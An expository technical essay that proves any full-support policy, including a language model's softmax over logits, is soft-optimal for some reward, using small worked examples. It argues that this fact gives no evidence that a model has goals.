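# Why every full-support policy is soft-optimal for some reward, and what this shows about goals

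## Policies, rewards and soft optimality

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. One can also start from a set of choices and look for a reward that would have made them the best ones. Researchers have applied this approach to large language models, the networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, the model computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that these logits are always the values that an optimal agent would assign to the tokens, for some reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and claims that next-token training builds a reward into the logits, one that reflects the logical consistency of the training text. But the argument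 in *From r to Q* doesn't depend on training, so it implies that even the logits of a network with random weights, which produces gibberish, are an optimal agent's values for some reward.

"Optimal" has a technical meaning here, so calling a model an "optimal agent" does not by itself imply that it has aims or that it plans. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions for their effect on some outcome, so that its choices change when the effects of its actions change. Learned optimisation is a search inside a trained network that selects among options by an objective the network represents internally. Whether the logits have anything to do with either depends on the technical meaning of "optimal", which takes some setup to define.

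### A decision process with four outcomes

Suppose a generator writes strings of exactly two letters, each A or B. The *state* is what it has written so far (nothing, "A" or "B"), and the *action* is the next letter. The *transition* is the rule for getting from one state to the next, which here is to append the letter. In other decision processes the transition can be random (a robot that tries to turn left may slip), but appending a letter always has the same result.

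The *reward* r(s,a) is a number attached to taking action a in state s. Suppose writing A first earns 1 and writing B first earns 0. After an A, writing either letter earns 0. After a B, writing A earns 2 and writing B earns 0. The string BA therefore has total reward 2, AA and AB have 1 each, and BB has 0.

A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. Processes that never end usually need γ below 1 to keep the total reward finite. The two-letter strings end, so γ can be 1 here. The states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

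A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). It has *full support* if it gives every available action a probability above zero in every state. For example, a generator that flips a fair coin for each letter has full support, but one that always writes BA does not.

### Ordinary and soft optimality

On the ordinary definition, an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total discounted reward. In the example, that policy writes B and then A every time, for a total of 2. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that there is always a deterministic optimal policy. The best choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. If the reward for an initial A rises from 1 to 1.99, the optimal policy still never begins with A, but at 2.01 it always does.

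A policy that mixes two actions is optimal in the ordinary sense only if those actions tie for best. A full-support policy would need every action to tie in every state it can reach, and then every other policy would be optimal too. Ordinary optimality is therefore a poor fit for a language model, which spreads its probability over many tokens.

Soft optimality adds a bonus for randomness. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*,

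H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is 0 when one action has all the probability and log 2, about 0.69, for a fair coin (logarithms here are natural). A policy is *soft-optimal* if it maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where E is the average over the courses that events can take under the policy, and the *temperature* λ, a number above zero, sets the weight of the bonus. Cao and colleagues give smoothness and exploration as the reasons for adding it. There is another reason when the aim is to infer a reward from somebody's behaviour. People make mistakes, and as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the bonus lets a model treat a poor choice as a random slip instead of an impossibility. Nor does the bonus amount to a preference for dithering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses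 that if one action is clearly better, its advantage in reward can outweigh the entropy term.

Finding the soft-optimal policy takes two functions. The *soft Q-function* is the reward for an action now plus the soft value of what follows, and the *soft value* V collects the Q-values of a state into one number:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Here s′ is the next state, and V is 0 once the process has ended. The policy then comes from the Q-values by the *softmax*, which exponentiates each number and divides by the sum:

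π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The softmax is a consequence of the entropy bonus, and a few lines of algebra show why. Suppose the values of all later states are already known. In state s the task is to pick probabilities m(a) that maximise Σₐ m(a)Q(s,a) + λH(m). Write p for the softmax of Q/λ. By the definition of p, Q(s,a) equals λ log p(a) + V(s). Putting this into the expression turns it into

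V(s) − λ Σₐ m(a) log( m(a)/p(a) ).

The sum in the last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when m and p are the same. So the best choice is m = p, the softmax, and the best attainable value is V(s). The algebra also gives the identity Q(s,a) − V(s) = λ log π(a|s), which much of the later argument uses. We can use it to build a reward for any full-support policy.

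We can work backwards through the example with λ = 1. After an A, both letters have a Q-value of 0, so the soft value of the state "A" is log(1 + 1) = 0.69. After a B, the Q-values are 2 for A and 0 for B, so the soft value of "B" is log(e² + 1) = 2.13. At the start, Q is therefore 1 + 0.69 = 1.69 for A and 0 + 2.13 = 2.13 for B. The softmax gives B a probability of 61% at the start, and after a B it gives A a probability of 88%.

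| String | Total reward | Probability under the soft-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| BA | 2 | 53% |
| AA | 1 | 20% |
| AB | 1 | 20% |
| BB | 0 | 7% |

This policy earns 1.46 in expected reward and 1.16 in entropy, 2.63 altogether after rounding. Always writing BA is no longer the best policy, because it earns 2 in reward and no entropy. The bonus also narrows A's disadvantage as a first letter. Without it, the best string that begins with A earns a full point less than BA, but the gap between the two soft Q-values is only 0.43, because after an A the generator can choose the next letter by a fair coin flip, which adds entropy without losing reward. The policy also no longer switches suddenly when the reward for an initial A passes 2. Raising that reward from 1.99 to 2.01 raises the probability of an initial A from 63.6% to 64.0%.

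The lower the temperature λ, the closer soft optimality is to ordinary optimality. At λ = 0.1 the soft-optimal policy begins with B 99.99% of the time, and at λ = 10 it does so 50.1% of the time. V is a softened maximum. With n actions, it lies between the largest Q-value and the largest Q-value plus λ log n, a bound that *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) states for λ = 1. As λ approaches zero, so does λ log n, and V approaches the largest Q-value.

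Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change an ordinarily optimal policy, but it does change a soft-optimal one, as Gleave and Toyer note. Doubling every reward in the example has the same effect as halving the temperature, and raises the probability of an initial B from 61% to 79%. A reward therefore has a definite scale only once λ is fixed.

The backward calculation works because the strings end. In a process without an end, V and Q depend on each other, and there is no last step to start from. The values can still be found if γ is below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that, when evaluating a given policy, each pass through the equations multiplies any error by at most γ, so repeated passes converge on a single answer for any bounded reward.

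### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward make no difference to the policy. The best known is *potential shaping*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for each step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged in the ordinary sense. They also showed that it is the only kind of added term with that guarantee if one assumes nothing further about the decision process.

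The added terms cancel along any trajectory, meaning any sequence of states and actions. Over two steps they come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀),

and the potential of the state in the middle has dropped out. Over T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever the process ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the generator cannot affect that, since it does not choose where it starts.

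In the example, let the state "A" have a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Writing A first now earns 6 instead of 1, and writing either letter after it earns −5 instead of 0. The total rewards for the four strings and the policy are unchanged, even though the first step alone would suggest that the new reward strongly favours A.

The condition on the end states is needed because a potential of 5 on the finished string AA, and 0 everywhere else, would never cancel, so it would act as an extra reward for writing AA. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) accordingly describes the 1999 result as applying to processes that run forever or have an absorbing state, which the process never leaves once it enters.

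Shaping also leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. The entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward, so shaping changes every policy's score by the same −Φ(s₀), and the same policy still scores highest. Gleave and Toyer prove this another way, by showing that shaping lowers the soft Q-value of every action in a state s by Φ(s), which doesn't change the softmax over actions.

### Text generation as a decision process

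The two-letter generator is a small case of the *token-level decision process*. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues use, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token from the vocabulary, and the transition appends that token to the state. The text finishes with a special end token, after which there is no more reward, and rewards are not discounted. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same construction with a fixed maximum length.

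A language model turns its logits into probabilities with a softmax, often after dividing them by a sampling temperature. This is the formula for the soft-optimal policy, with the logits in place of Q. Rafailov and colleagues treat the logits as Q and the sampling temperature as λ, so V is λ times the log of the sum that normalises the softmax. They add that the corresponding reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

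The identification leaves one constant free in every state. Adding 10 to both logits after a B doesn't change any probabilities, but it raises the soft value of "B" from 2.13 to 12.13. The rewards for the second letter rise to 12 and 10, and the reward for writing B first must drop from 0 to −10 so that the logits at the start remain correct Q-values. This is potential shaping again, with a potential of −10 on "B". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the same correspondence in general form.

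A softmax policy has full support when its logits are finite, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Even a token whose logit is 50 below the highest one has a nonzero probability, at most about 2 in 10²² at a temperature of 1. This is true of both trained and untrained networks. A logit of minus infinity, however, gives a token zero probability. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses such logits to rule out every token except the end token when a text reaches its maximum length. Sampling software that discards unlikely tokens, or always picks the most likely one, also removes full support, although the underlying softmax still has it.

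Blondel and colleagues derive the soft equations for text differently, without an agent. They give each complete text a weight equal to the exponential of its total reward, and make its probability proportional to that weight. The chain rule of probability then splits this distribution over whole texts into next-token probabilities, which satisfy the soft equations. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of a partial text is the log of the total weight of all its completions, leaving out reward already earned. In the example, the two strings that begin with B have weights e² and 1, so the soft value of "B" is the log of their sum, 2.13. That sum is easy with two letters, but with a real vocabulary the number of texts grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, and nobody can compute the sum exactly.

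### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who fine-tune a language model on human preferences do not usually want it to drift far from the model they began with. So they replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is often the model as it stood after training on example answers. The objective becomes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − λ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ)) ) ].

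Expanding the KL term gives the entropy bonus plus an extra reward of λ log π_ref(a|s) for each action. Soft optimality with a reference policy is therefore ordinary soft optimality with a different reward, and the earlier equations apply once Q includes the extra term. In the usual practice, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the reward learned from human judgements is given only at the final token, while the reference term applies at every token. Without discounting, the soft-optimal probability of a whole text is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(total reward/λ).

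Suppose the reference policy in the example begins with A 90% of the time and picks the second letter by a fair coin. With the original rewards and λ = 1, the soft-optimal policy begins with B only 15% of the time, compared with 61% under the plain entropy bonus. The rewards raise the probability of B above the reference policy's 10%, but the penalty limits the increase. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the soft-optimal policy does too, whatever the action's reward, because taking it would incur an infinite penalty. The soft-optimal policy therefore has full support only if the reference policy does.

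A uniform reference policy gives the entropy version, as *Soft Q(λ)* observes, except for a constant penalty of λ log n per step. This penalty does not affect which policy is optimal when all texts have the same length. When lengths vary and there is no discounting, it slightly penalizes longer texts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the shaping result to this setting, so potentials cancel here too.

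### Notation

The temperature is λ throughout, as in Cao and colleagues and in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *LC-ERD* write it as α, Rafailov and colleagues as β, and *Soft Q(λ)* as τ, since the λ in its title stands for something else. Elsewhere β often means the inverse, 1/λ, so a higher β makes a policy less random. Blondel and colleagues and *Beyond Imitation* set the temperature to 1 and leave it out of their formulas. Gleave and Toyer do the same, but use λ for a number that multiplies the reward. In formulas without a temperature, the reward is in units of λ.

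## How to write down a reward that makes any full-support policy optimal

Every soft-optimal policy satisfies Q(s,a) − V(s) = λ log π(a|s). Q is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so one can write it out and solve for the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here the reward comes first, and π and V follow from it. Cao and colleagues run the equation in the other direction. They take any full-support policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, and define a reward by

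r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

By their Theorem 1, π is soft-optimal for this reward, the soft value of each state is v(s), and no other reward gives both π and v. To *rationalise* a policy is to give a reward for which it is soft-optimal. We can therefore rationalise every full-support policy, with one reward for each choice of v. The numbers in v need not come from the policy or from anything else about the process, and could even be generated at random.

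The simplest choice is v = 0 in every state, which gives the *log-probability reward*, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). This reward is never positive, and it is lowest for the actions the policy takes least often. Any other v adds v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which is potential shaping with the potential Φ = −v. Shaping doesn't change the soft-optimal policy, so proving the theorem for v = 0 would be enough. But the direct proof is just as short, and it also shows that the soft value is v.

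### Proof for a process that ends

Backward induction begins with the last states and works back one step at a time to the start. Let v be 0 after the process ends, as V is.

Take a state s and suppose that the soft value equals v in every state that can come next. At the last step this is true, because the process is then over and both numbers are 0. The Q-value of an action in s is its reward plus γE[v(s′)], and the reward contains the same term with a minus sign. The two cancel:

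Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s)

Dividing by λ and exponentiating turns this into exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). The soft value of s is then

V(s) = λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So the soft value equals v in s as well, and the soft-optimal policy there is exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), which is π(a|s). The same argument now applies to the states one step before s.

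The proof requires only that the policy's probabilities are above zero, so that their logarithms exist, and that they sum to 1. It holds however the policy came about and whether or not its choices make sense.

Only one reward makes π soft-optimal with value v, because any such reward must satisfy the equation at the top of this section with V = v, and that equation determines the reward for every state and action.

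Cao and colleagues allow a final reward that depends on the final state, and v must then equal that reward in that state. They also let the policy and the reward depend on the step number. In text generation, depending on the step number adds nothing, because the state already contains all the tokens so far, which determine the step number.

### Proof for a process without an end

When a process never ends, there is no last step to start from. Cao and colleagues assume a discount factor below 1 and a finite number of states, and show that the soft value cannot differ from v anywhere. Let V be the true soft value under the constructed reward, and let d(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy. Putting the reward into the definition of V gives

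exp(d(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γ E[d(s′)]),

where E averages over the next states that action a can lead to. Setting d to zero everywhere solves this equation. The proof has to rule out every other solution, and it does so with Jensen's inequality: the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials.

Consider the state where d is smallest, and call its value there d_min. By Jensen's inequality, the right-hand side is at least the exponential of γ times the average of d over the possible next states. That average cannot be below d_min, so d_min ≥ γ d_min, which is impossible if d_min is negative and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, a d_min of −1 would require −1 ≥ −0.9.

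Now consider the state where d is largest, with value d_max. By Jensen's inequality, applied to the average inside each exponential, the right-hand side is at most an average of the numbers exp(γ d(s′)). None of these numbers is above exp(γ d_max), because d is never above d_max. So d_max ≤ γ d_max, and d_max cannot be positive. The discrepancy is therefore zero in every state, so V = v, and the policy follows as before.

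Without discounting, this argument breaks down. Suppose a machine flips a coin forever, with a single state to which both heads and tails return. At γ = 1 and λ = 1, the soft value has to satisfy

V = V + log( exp(r(heads)) + exp(r(tails)) ).

If both rewards are log ½, the logarithm is 0 and every number V is a solution. If both rewards are 0, the equation becomes V = V + 0.69, which has no solution because the entropy bonus adds up without limit. This can't happen if the discount factor is below 1 or the episode is guaranteed to end.

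### A two-step example

This example uses the same generator of two-letter strings, with λ = γ = 1, but starts from a policy, with no reward specified. The generator writes A first with probability 0.8. After an A, it writes A or B with equal probability. After a B, it writes A with probability 0.9.

With v = 0, the rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities. Writing A first earns log 0.8 = −0.223, and writing B first earns log 0.2 = −1.609. The table shows all six rewards, along with those for two other choices of v.

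| Choice | Probability | Reward with v = 0 | Reward with v = 3 after A | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.8 | −0.223 | −3.223 | 0 |
| B first | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | 0 |
| A after A | 0.5 | −0.693 | 2.307 | −0.916 |
| B after A | 0.5 | −0.693 | 2.307 | −0.916 |
| A after B | 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −1.715 |
| B after B | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 | −3.912 |

For the fourth column, v is 3 in the state "A" and 0 elsewhere. The reward for writing A first falls by 3, to −3.223, and the reward for either letter after it rises by 3, to 2.307. Writing B first now has a higher immediate reward than writing A first, but the policy is unchanged, which we can check by working backwards. The soft value of "A" is log(2 × exp(2.307)) = 3, so the Q-value of writing A first is −3.223 + 3 = −0.223, and the Q-value of writing B first is −1.609. These are the logarithms of 0.8 and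 0.2, so the softmax returns the original probabilities.

A value smaller than 3 can also reverse the ranking. The log-probabilities of the two first letters differ by log 4, about 1.39, so B gets the higher immediate reward whenever v is higher after A than after B by more than that amount. Someone who saw only the rewards for the first letter couldn't tell which letter the generator usually writes.

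The last column comes from setting v to the log-probability of the text so far, which is −0.223 in the state "A" and −1.609 in the state "B". The reward for the first letter is then zero, and the reward for the second letter is the log-probability of the whole string, for example log(0.8 × 0.5) = −0.916 for AA. This works for any text generator because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text, so the log-probability of that text is a function of the state.

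So any full-support generator is also soft-optimal for some reward given only at the end of the text, the kind developers usually use in training, as in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026). Blondel and colleagues show that each next-token model matches exactly one model that scores whole texts.

### An agent that never needs to look ahead

With v = 0, every soft value is zero. After a B in the example, the expected reward for the second letter is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325. The entropy of that choice is 0.325, so the expected reward and the entropy bonus sum to zero. After an A, the expected reward is −0.693 and the entropy is 0.693, which also sum to zero.

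An agent that maximises the log-probability reward can therefore ignore the future. Its Q-values equal its immediate rewards, and their softmax is the policy. It doesn't need to know which state an action leads to or how many steps are left, and its policy would be the same at any discount factor.

The algebra for the whole objective makes this plainer. Suppose that some other policy m collects the log-probability reward of π. In each state, its expected reward plus its entropy bonus is

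λ Σₐ m(a|s) log π(a|s) + λ H(m(·|s)) = −λ KL(m(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

The total score of m is thus minus λ times its discounted divergence from π, summed over the states it visits. The score is never positive, and it is zero only if m agrees with π in every state it visits, so maximising this reward with the entropy bonus means copying π. In the example, always writing AA scores −0.92, even though no string is more likely than AA.

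Cao and colleagues call an agent whose soft value is constant *myopic*, and they argue that many methods for inferring rewards from behaviour implicitly assume such an agent. These methods make the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. Cao and colleagues find that, in terms of soft optimality, this amounts to choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. However, they note in their appendix that the trajectory model agrees with a soft-optimal agent that looks ahead when transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, and differs from it when transitions are random.

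The same appendix examines guided cost learning, an algorithm that fits a reward to whole trajectories. If the reward may vary with the step number, the algorithm can fit a soft-optimal agent perfectly by returning Q − V, up to a constant at each step. At λ = 1 this is the log-probability reward. So even if the agent accepted losses for many steps to reach a distant payoff, the algorithm could return a reward under which the same behavior requires no look-ahead.

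Other choices of v do require looking ahead. With the end-only reward in the example, the first letter earns nothing either way, so an agent that ignored the future would pick it by a fair coin flip. It has to take the second letter into account to get 80% and 20%. With v = 3 after A, an agent that ignored the future would write A first only 17% of the time. The same policy is soft-optimal for all three rewards, so the policy alone doesn't determine how far ahead an agent would have to look.

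### Logits as Q-values

For a language model, the logits supply a ready-made v. Write ℓ(s,a) for the logit of token a after the text s, and set

v(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(ℓ(s,a)/λ).

This is the soft value with the logits as Q, also known as the log partition function. Then λ log π(a|s) + v(s) is the logit itself. Without discounting, the formula of Cao and colleagues becomes

r(s,a) = ℓ(s,a) − v(s′),

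the logit of the chosen token minus the log partition function of the text that includes it. After the final token there is no further text and v is 0, so the reward for that token is its logit.

Rafailov and colleagues reach this conclusion through their Lemma 1, which states that rewards and soft Q-functions in the token-level process correspond one to one. To show that every Q-function comes from some reward, they write down the reward Q(s,a) − V(s′). To show that this reward is unique, they suppose that two different rewards share a Q-function and work back from the ends of the texts to the first place where the rewards differ. The rewards after that place are the same, so the soft values that follow are equal. The Q-values at that place must therefore differ, which contradicts the assumption that the two rewards share a Q-function.

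They remark that this proof fails in processes that can return to an earlier state. Text generation can't do this, since every token makes the text longer. The formula Q(s,a) − V(s′) holds whether or not states can repeat, because a Q-function determines V and so determines the reward in any deterministic process. But when states can repeat, a reward can have no Q-function, or more than one, as with the endless coin flipper at γ = 1. Earlier work on the correspondence assumed a discount factor below 1, which developers of language models don't usually use. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the lemma and draws the same contrast.

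*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* lets a text run until an end token, with no fixed length, so a text that never reaches the token has no last step from which to work backwards. In practice, a length limit removes this problem. Even without a limit, the log-probability reward still makes the policy soft-optimal, because the divergence formula above adds up terms that are never positive and doesn't need a last step.

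Rafailov and colleagues caution that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. This is because adding a constant to all of a state's logits leaves the policy unchanged but can shift the implied rewards by any amount, and the constant can differ between states. Standard next-token training doesn't prevent large shifts, since its loss depends only on the probabilities. The implied rewards can therefore change sharply from one token to the next even when the text reads normally.

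Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, restate the result and write each token's reward as its logit minus the log partition function at the next token. They extend this to whole steps of reasoning by treating a block of tokens as one action, whose probability is the product of its token probabilities and whose reward is the sum of its token rewards. The intermediate log partition functions cancel in that sum, leaving λ times the log-probability of the block, plus the soft value before the block minus the soft value after it.

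Zhang and colleagues also use the correspondence to train models. They estimate the values of partial solutions by searching over possible continuations, and adjust the model so that its log-probabilities relative to a reference model match those estimates. Three rounds of this raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 74.6% to 80.6%. The proposition about Q-functions was already true of the model before this training, and the improvement came from training on values derived from correct answers.

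*LC-ERD* first argues in its appendix that next-token training has the same solutions as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. It then recovers a reward from the logits. This recovery step works on any logits, so its success is likewise no evidence that training put a reward there.

### A fair die and an untrained network

A fair die lands on each face with probability 1/6. For a single roll at λ = 1, the log-probability reward is log(1/6) = −1.79 for every face. Setting v = 1.79 at the state before the roll raises each reward to 0. The die is soft-optimal for a reward that is the same for every face. A loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time has log-probability rewards of −0.69 for a six and −2.30 for each other face.

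Stranger rewards also fit the fair die. Suppose it rolls forever, with the last face as the state and a discount factor of 0.9. Let v be 100 when the last face was a six and 0 otherwise. Then rolling a six lowers the reward for that roll by 90 and raises the reward for the next roll by 100. This looks like the reward of someone who dislikes sixes but is compensated for each one. The soft-optimal policy still rolls every face with probability 1/6, because the 100 comes one roll later and is discounted to 90, which exactly offsets the reduction.

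Suppose an untrained network has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, including the end token, and every logit is 0. At λ = 1, the log-probability reward is −10.82 for each token, whatever the text so far. If the logits are instead read as Q-values, the reward is 0 for the end token and −10.82 for every other token, because the log partition function of every unfinished text is 10.82. The network still picks the end token only once in 50,000 tries, even though that token has the highest immediate reward, because the soft value of an unfinished text is 10.82, which cancels the penalty for continuing. All of that value comes from the entropy bonus on later tokens.

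Real untrained networks have random weights, so their logits vary a little from token to token. The construction turns these random differences into differences in reward. If the logit for "teapot" after "The dog" happens to be 0.3 higher than the logit for "barked", the log-probability reward for "teapot" is also 0.3 higher. Each training step changes the logits and therefore the implied reward, and the new policy is exactly soft-optimal for the new reward, whether or not the network has learned anything.

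### Where the construction stops

The theorem does not cover a policy that gives an available action zero probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Common ways of sampling from language models can give tokens zero probability. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and greedy decoding takes the most likely token. In the two-letter example, top-p sampling with p = 0.75 would discard B as a first letter, since A alone has 80%.

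Finite rewards can approximate such a policy as closely as one likes. At λ = 1 and v = 0, a reward of −13.8 for writing B first gives a probability of one in a million, and −27.6 gives one in a trillion, but no finite reward gives exactly zero. Alternatively, one can declare the discarded tokens unavailable in that state. The theorem then applies to the remaining tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The list of permitted actions then specifies part of the behaviour in place of the reward, and with top-k or top-p sampling the model's own probabilities determine that list.

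Some rewards also make greedy decoding optimal in the ordinary sense, without the entropy bonus (λ = 0), though not in the soft sense. Any reward that is zero for the token it picks and negative for all others does this, because greedy decoding then gets a total of zero and no policy can do better. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward also works in a process that never ends, since every action is then optimal.

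The theorem can also fail if the range of rewards and the temperature are both fixed. Suppose that every reward must lie between 0 and 1 and that λ = 1. At the last step of the two-letter example, there are no later rewards to consider, so the Q-values of the two letters can differ by at most 1, and the likelier letter can have a probability of at most 73%. But after a B, the generator writes A 90% of the time, which requires a difference of log 9, or 2.20, so no permitted reward makes this policy soft-optimal.

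Action probabilities can differ by a larger factor at earlier steps, because differences in later rewards add to the difference in Q. In an endless process with the same number of actions in every state, two Q-values can differ by at most the width of the permitted reward range divided by 1 − γ. With a width of 1 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 10, so at λ = 1 one action can be up to about 22,000 times as likely as another.

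A limit on the rewards alone doesn't restrict the policy if the temperature is free. Lowering λ to 0.45 reduces the required reward difference after a B to 0.99, and suitable rewards for the other letters then rationalise the whole example within the limits. Any full-support policy with finitely many states and actions has a smallest probability, p_min, so its log-probability reward never falls below λ log p_min. Every such policy therefore fits within some limit, though at a fixed temperature no single limit is wide enough for all of them.

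The construction also requires the policy to depend only on the state. Suppose a generator tosses a hidden coin before each two-letter string. On heads it writes each letter as A with probability 0.9, and on tails it writes each letter as B with probability 0.9. It produces AA 41% of the time. Suppose also that the state records only how many letters have been written. The generator writes A half the time at each step, averaged over the coin toss, but a policy that depended only on the state and wrote A half the time at each step would produce AA only 25% of the time. No reward on these states makes the generator soft-optimal, because a soft-optimal policy uses the same probabilities whenever it is in the same state. As Cao and colleagues note, an optimal agent in a Markov decision process gains nothing from remembering more than the state.

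But the problem doesn't arise if the state is the text so far. If the first letter is A, the hidden coin was probably heads, and the chance of a second A is 82%. A policy that writes A first half the time, and repeats the first letter 82% of the time, produces every string exactly as often as the generator with the coin. This policy has full support and depends only on the text, so the theorem applies. The same reasoning applies to any hidden variable that affects a single text, since the chain rule turns every distribution over texts into next-token probabilities.

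The theorem does not cover dependence between one text and another. For example, a program might change its sampling temperature with the load on the server. The theorem then rationalises the program's average behaviour over busy and quiet periods, but not its behaviour in either. Rationalising the program itself would require including the server load in the state.

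## Whether being soft-optimal for some reward is evidence of having goals

The log-probability reward exists even for systems that nobody would credit with goals. This gives a short argument:

1. Every full-support policy is soft-optimal for some reward.
2. Some full-support policies belong to systems without goals.
3. So being soft-optimal for some reward does not imply having goals.

The first premise is the theorem of Cao and colleagues. The second needs only one example. A fair die is enough, but a table of word pairs is closer to a language model. We can make one by counting how often each word follows each other word in a body of text and adding one to every count so that none is zero. We then pick each new word in proportion to these counts. If only three words can follow "the", with adjusted counts of 6 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "mat", then "dog" follows "the" 60% of the time.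 At λ = 1, the table is exactly soft-optimal for rewards equal to its log-probabilities, which are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30.

A goal-directed system's choices change when the effects of its actions change, but the table's don't. If writing "dog" began to switch off the computer, the table would still write it 60% of the time. A die also doesn't roll more sixes when somebody offers money for them. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a similar case, a robot whose program contains only the rule to find blue things and shoot them with a laser. One could describe the robot as minimising the blue in its visual field, with an exception for holograms, but the essay compares this to "overfitting a curve".

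Someone could reject the second premise and say that the table does have a goal, which is to write "dog" 60% of the time. That is consistent, but then every full-support system has goals, and calling a language model goal-directed tells us only that its logits are finite. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also presents the AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that, because not all behaviour is dangerous, a notion of goal-directedness that fits any behaviour can't be a reason to expect danger.

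The argument doesn't show that language models lack goals. People have goals, and a person who occasionally picks each available option also has a full-support policy.

### The likelihood ratio

An observation can be evidence without being proof. Smoke doesn't imply fire, but it makes fire more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | goals) / P(observation | no goals)

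The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a language model has goals, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then learn that its policy is soft-optimal for some reward. The probability of this was 1 whether or not the model has goals, because the theorem covers every full-support policy. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. If only half of all systems without goals were soft-optimal for some reward, the ratio would have been 2, and the chance that the model has goals would have risen to 33%.

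This calculation assumes that the policy has full support, which for a language model follows from the softmax. If we didn't know that, then from the policy being soft-optimal for some reward we would learn only that every action has a probability above zero, which is a poor guide to whether the policy has goals. A die is soft-optimal for some reward, but a chess program that searches thousands of positions and always plays the move it rates highest is not soft-optimal for any finite reward.

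### "Some reward" and "this reward"

The ratio is 1 because the claim does not specify the reward. A claim that specifies the reward in advance can turn out false, so evidence can also support it.

Suppose someone proposes, before seeing any output, that the generator of two-letter strings is soft-optimal at λ = 1 for the original rewards from the first example. This hypothesis predicts BA 53% of the time, AA and AB 20% each, and BB 7%. The rival hypothesis, that the generator flips a fair coin for each letter, predicts 25% for every string. Each BA multiplies the odds in favour of the proposal by 2.14, each AA or AB by 0.79, and each BB by 0.29. Twenty strings made up of 11 BA, 4 AA, 4 AB and 1 BB would multiply the odds by about 180. If each string had appeared five times instead, the odds would have fallen by a factor of about 120.

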